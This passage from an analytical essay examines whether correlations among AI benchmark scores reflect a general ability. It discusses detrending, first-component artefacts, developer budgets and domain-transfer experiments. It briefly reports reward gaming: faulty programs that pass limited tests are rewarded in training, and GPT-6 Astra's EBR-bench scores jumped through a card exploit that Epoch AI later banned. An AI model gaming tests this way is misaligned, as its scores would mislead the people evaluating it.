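| Remove date and compute | Data, methods and skill among contemporaries | Testing for a common factor at similar levels of resources |
| Give all models the same task training | Compute and most other differences between base models | Choosing a base model to fine-tune |

Removing more variables doesn't always give a better answer. Suppose general ability has a variance of 4 among models released around the same time, 3 units of which come from differences in compute, and each benchmark adds a specific variance of 1. Two benchmarks then correlate at 0.8, or at 0.5 after the effect of compute is removed. A buyer should use 0.8, because a model that is better at everything is worth having even if the reason is a larger training run. A researcher who wants to know whether models with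 equal compute still differ in general ability should use 0.5.

Neither figure isolates a single ability inside the models. A rich developer can pay for better data in both maths and coding, and its models will then lead their contemporaries in both. Removing training compute takes out only part of that advantage, since money also buys data, staff and testing. A skilled team may also get higher scores on every benchmark from the same compute. An analyst could remove lasting differences between developers by measuring each model's scores against its developer's average, but most developers have too few models in a typical battery to leave much data after this adjustment.

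## Interpreting the correlations that remain

An analyst has to convert a detrended first-component share back to a fraction of the original variance, as with Krakauer's 77%, before comparing it with a raw share.

### Share and amount

Suppose, as an illustration, that release date explains 60% of the variance in each of five benchmarks and the first component explains 77% of the rest. Then 0.77 × 40% = 31% of the original variance is variation that the benchmarks share among models released at about the same time, and 9% is explained by neither release date nor the first component. If release date explained only 20%, the same 77% would represent 62% of the original variance. Two studies can therefore report the same detrended share even though one found twice as much shared variation as the other.

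If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, the trend, the shared part and the remainder have standard deviations of 15.5, 11.1 and 6.1 points. A model one standard deviation ahead of its contemporaries in the shared part therefore scores about 11 points higher. A buyer would care about a lead of that size, even though the trend accounts for twice as much variance as the shared part.

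The 31% slightly overstates what the benchmarks have in common, because a component also includes some of the variance specific to each benchmark. If five benchmarks all correlate at 0.71, the first component accounts for 77% of their variance, but a common factor would account for only 71%. Using 71% changes the split to 60%, 28% and 12%. The overstatement grows as the correlations weaken. With no residual correlation, the first component would still account for 20% of the remaining variance, or 8% of the original.

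### Why removing the first component makes correlations negative

Some analysts remove the first component instead of the date. The residual correlations then mean something different, because removing a dominant first component pushes their average below zero almost automatically, while removing the date can leave correlations of either sign.

Take K benchmarks that all correlate equally. Their first component is proportional to the plain average of the standardised scores, so removing it means subtracting each model's own average from each of its scores. The K remainders for any model then add up to zero. A sum that is always zero has no variance, and the variance of a sum is the total of the K variances and the K(K − 1) covariances. If every remainder has variance v and every pair has covariance c, then

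Kv + K(K − 1)c = 0

and the correlation, c / v, is −1 / (K − 1). That is −0.33 for four benchmarks, −0.25 for five and −0.09 for twelve.

Krakauer removed the first component from the five-benchmark battery and found an average correlation of −0.24, with seven of the ten pairs negative. Krakauer interprets this as trade-offs between knowledge and code, and between grade-school arithmetic and competition mathematics, but one ability plus unrelated noise would also give an average of about −0.25. The formula applies almost exactly here because the five weights on the first component are nearly equal, between 0.44 and 0.46.

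The sign can mislead for individual pairs too. GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlate at −0.80 after removing the first component, but at +0.47 after removing the date trend. A model that is one standard deviation ahead of its contemporaries on GSM8K and two ahead on GPQA Diamond appears behind on GSM8K when compared with its own average of 1.5, even though it is better than they are at both. If training for one skill damaged another, the correlation among contemporaries should fall and might turn negative. All ten of Krakauer's detrended correlations stayed positive, although differences in budget between developers could hide a modest trade-off.

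The pattern across pairs is more informative than the average. After the first component is removed, MATH and GPQA Diamond correlate at +0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at +0.53. If the true correlation for every pair were −0.25, a sample of 19 independent models would usually give a value between −0.63 and +0.23. These two pairs and the −0.80 correlation all fall outside that range.

Uneven noise can also produce extreme correlations. If only one of the five benchmarks contained any noise, it would correlate at −1 with each of the others, and they would correlate at +1 with each other. But Krakauer's benchmarks form two positive pairs, with all four correlations between the pairs negative. With equal weights, one ability plus uneven noise can't produce that pattern. Two benchmarks correlate positively only if both contain unusually little noise, and if that were true of both pairs, at least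 one correlation between the pairs would also be positive.

There is a hint of a small second dimension, with the second component accounting for 6.6% of the variance in the raw scores. This component could also arise from models approaching the ceiling on different benchmarks at different times, since removing the first component doesn't remove every effect of date.

Krakauer checked whether the correlations were stable by repeating the calculation within each of the two middle periods, removing that period's own first component. Among four benchmarks, four of the six correlations had the same sign in both periods, which Krakauer takes as evidence that the trade-offs are genuine. But all four were negative, and removing the first component from four benchmarks forces the average correlation towards −0.33. With eight models in one period and seven in the other, one ability plus noise would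 also leave about four of the six signs unchanged. The correlation between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond is better evidence because it was well below −0.33 in both periods (−0.74 in the first and −0.77 in the second), but it is still only suggestive with seven models in each period.

### When a second dimension is established

Parallel analysis rejected Krakauer's second component (an eigenvalue of 0.35 against a threshold of 1.48), though the threshold is too strict when the first component is this large. Greg Burnham's 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, the source of the "deep" and "contingent" worlds, came closer to finding a second dimension.

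Burnham used benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, and kept each model's best result across reasoning settings. The first component explained about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive, ranging from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond. The borderline second component had positive weights on tests of office work and computer use (0.35 to 0.42) and negative weights on video understanding (−0.35) and the hardest FrontierMath tier (−0.26). The five models at one end of this component were all Claude models, and the five at the other end were all from OpenAI.

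Release date probably doesn't explain this second component, since both groups include models from 2024 and 2025. Missing data are a bigger worry, because Burnham filled each gap using the five models with the most similar scores. Those models will often come from the same developer as the model with the gap, which could exaggerate the differences between developers.

An analyst could test this by repeating the analysis without the Claude models. If the other models still show a contrast between agentic work on one side and vision and mathematics on the other, the component probably describes two kinds of skill. If the contrast disappears, the component describes one developer's priorities. Either way, a convincing second dimension should reappear with similar weights in models released after the analysis and help predict left-out scores, as the extra factors did in Zhu's test.

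Answers to individual questions allow a stricter comparison than benchmark totals. Hardy and colleagues set up rival models of these answers. In one, each benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability. In another, a single general ability accounts for everything the questions have in common, and the rest is noise. If questions from the same benchmark remain correlated after accounting for the general ability, that ability isn't enough to explain the correlations.

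Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* presents separate versions of the capability index for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. For maths and software, it keeps the difficulty and slope of each benchmark from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from the benchmarks in that field alone. A model that scores 160 in maths and 155 overall does as well on maths benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160.

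These scores don't establish that maths and software are separate dimensions. A model needs results on only two benchmarks in a field to get a score there, so a five-point gap may be noise. Epoch AI also rescales each field's version of the index so that the two reference models keep their scores from the general index. Two fields that progressed at very different rates would therefore seem to rise together, and Epoch AI warns against using the scores to compare long-term trends. The scores can still show a sudden jump in one field, or a family of models whose score in a field moves from below its general level to above it.

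A full multi-dimensional index estimates several abilities for each AI model, along with each benchmark's weight on each ability. With four dimensions and scores for only 6% of model-benchmark pairs, the data are so sparse that repeated runs of the same statistical model can settle on different axes. Assuming that each release tends to improve on its predecessor can make the runs agree, but it also builds the time trend into the estimated abilities. Including human test-takers may require a second dimension even if the AI models differ along only one, because people find abstract puzzles easy and graduate-level science hard, while many AI models show the opposite pattern.

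### What a surviving factor could be

A general factor that remains after detrending could reflect a shared underlying ability, but it could also result from developers spending separately on each ability. Separate spending produces a general factor if some developers can afford to improve everything at once and others can't.

Suppose each developer buys training data for every skill separately, in proportion to its budget. Differences in budget add a variance of 1 to each skill, and luck specific to that skill adds 0.4. Any two skills then correlate at 1 / 1.4 = 0.71 among models released at the same time. This matches the average Krakauer found after detrending, even though no skill in this example helps any other.

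Psychologists have proposed explanations that lie between these two. Krakauer cites Godfrey Thomson, who argued in 1916 that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of small processes. If each benchmark depends on 100 equally important and unrelated skills, and any two benchmarks share 71 of them, their scores correlate at 0.71. A developer who improves one of the shared skills raises several scores at once, even though no single ability underlies them. Training on much the same internet text could give language models overlaps of this kind.

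The explanations imply different forecasts. If developers pay for each skill separately, Burnham expects all capabilities to keep improving only while investment grows fast enough to cover them all. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) leaves the matter open but suggests one possible common cause, the length of text over which a system can sustain coherent reasoning. An analyst could test this by measuring that length for each model and checking how much of the residual correlation disappears when it is held constant.

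### Why a vanished factor would not refute general ability

Even if the residual correlations fell to zero, models could still have a general ability, because correlations only reflect differences between models. The ADeLe Team, whose evaluation method rates tasks by how much they demand of 18 capabilities, point out that a capability shared by most models of a generation explains no variance, so factor analysis won't find it. The same is true of a capability that most of them lack.

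For example, all five benchmarks in Krakauer's battery require a model to understand written English. Since all the models can, reading contributes almost nothing to the correlations. General reasoning could also contribute very little if leading developers' models reached nearly the same level at the same time. It would still affect every score, and it might have improved enormously since the year before.

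The ADeLe Team therefore prefer to define the capabilities in advance and measure how often a model succeeds as the demand on each one rises. A capability that every model shares then appears as a high level on the scale instead of dropping out of the analysis. Factor studies have found one, two or three factors, and the team attribute some of this disagreement to narrow benchmark batteries. Burnham's, in their view, consisted mostly of reasoning and mathematics.

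### Training on one domain and testing on others

Experiments can show whether changing one skill affects the others, which correlations can't. Training a model on maths should also raise its science and logic scores if a single ability governs performance, but only its maths scores if the skills are separate.

*When Domains Interact* (2026) comes close to this design. It trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on one domain at a time by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Maths scores improved with training on any of the four domains. Science scores improved somewhat with training on other domains, while logic and puzzle scores hardly changed except with training on their own data.

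| Test | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science (GPQA) | 9.6% | 36.9% | 27.3 |
| Logic | 22.3% | 25.9% | 3.6 |
| Puzzles | 1.5% | 3.9% | 2.3 |

These results fit neither a single ability that lifts all scores equally nor completely separate skills. Part of the large gain in science may come from the model learning to give a usable answer. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%, and a model that starts below 10% is probably failing to give a usable answer much of the time. Some of the apparent transfer to maths could have the same cause.

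Transfer can also run mostly in one direction. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained small models to pick the best of several candidate answers. Training on maths solutions also made the models better at choosing between programs, but training on programs helped little with maths. Coding may depend on mathematical skill more than maths depends on coding skill. Or the training on programs may have been weaker, because a faulty program can pass a limited set of tests and be rewarded as correct. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by comparing models that had made equal gains in the domain they were trained on.

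*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) looked at finished models instead. It evaluated more than 20 open-weight reasoning models, all strong at maths, on other kinds of reasoning and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation. The gains in maths carried over in only some of the models, so better maths does not *always* bring better general performance. The evidence that gains transferred in the models whose other scores rose is weaker, because the developers may have trained those models on the other tasks too.

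A good experiment would start several copies of one model from the same point, give each the same amount of training in a different domain, and test them all on tasks from outside those domains. *GlyphBench* (2026) meets the last condition by comparing training on games, maths and code using a separate set of reasoning tasks, because the rewards that models earn during training aren't comparable between domains. Such an experiment could also test whether the general factor corresponds to one trainable ability. If it does, training in any domain should raise scores on the other benchmarks roughly in proportion to their loadings on the factor.

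Most of these experiments use small models, so they may understate transfer in frontier systems. Epoch AI reports that leading models do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones on MirrorCode, a test of rebuilding large software packages from scratch. It considers it much less clear how well models generalise to tasks far from the training data, including those where answers are hard to verify.

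### Unfamiliar tests and single developers

Burnham suggested finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether it correlates with the general component. This test is most convincing among models released close together. If no developer has trained for a skill, separate training for each skill can't explain why models that lead their contemporaries on other benchmarks also lead on this one. Burnham saw two obstacles. Outsiders don't know a model's training data, so they don't know what is unusual for it, and benchmarks on which the best models do badly tend to attract the most attention.

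In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the total variance in scores on ten ordinary benchmarks across 156 models. They then gave ten models, all from 2025, three tests they had adapted from human neuropsychology. The tests involve searching boxes for hidden tokens, sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning, and completing a matrix of patterns. The models' overall scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on 11 ordinary benchmarks.

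The image version of the pattern test was an exception, correlating at only 0.09 with the same average but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. Visual reasoning may be partly separate from the general factor. But the samples are tiny. The standard 95% confidence interval for the 0.86 runs from 0.50 to 0.97, and the 0.87 comes from six models, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.99.

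Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) is a test that is harder to prepare for. It contains 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, and the task is to find the best next move. Epoch AI keeps the game's identity secret so that developers can't train for it. Models have still improved on the puzzles, which is some of the better evidence that progress extends beyond what developers deliberately train. The improvement doesn't show how far progress extends, since a model's training data may include a good deal about a well-known game.

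Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* uses an obscure board game that takes an experienced player two to four hours. Models play it ten times, taking notes, and only the last two games count. In the summer of 2026, models showed no measurable improvement from practice. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more of the game's 21 objectives after a full run than when it played only two games, and other frontier models gained two or three. Unusual tests have their own problems, though. GPT-6 Astra's scores jumped when it learned to exploit a card that bypasses much of the game's strategy, and Epoch AI has since banned the card. Epoch AI also plots scores on the game against its general index. The plot would be a better test of a common ability if both axes showed the residuals after regressing scores on release date.

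Comparing successive models from one developer removes many of the differences in budget, staff and data between companies. The newsletter Signal to Noise gives an example from early 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved about 12% of Epoch AI's chess puzzles, and a Claude Opus model solved 10% five months later. GPT-5.2 solved 49%. With 100 puzzles, chance could easily explain the difference between the two Claude models, but not their gap with GPT-5.2. The newsletter concludes that the choice of training data matters a great deal.

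That reading is plausible and favours separate efforts, but a single pair of models can't establish it. The positions in Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* are new, but any developer can train for chess. Running each developer's successive releases on both the chess puzzles and the mystery game would be a better test. A developer that had simply invested in chess should pull ahead on the puzzles but not on the mystery game.
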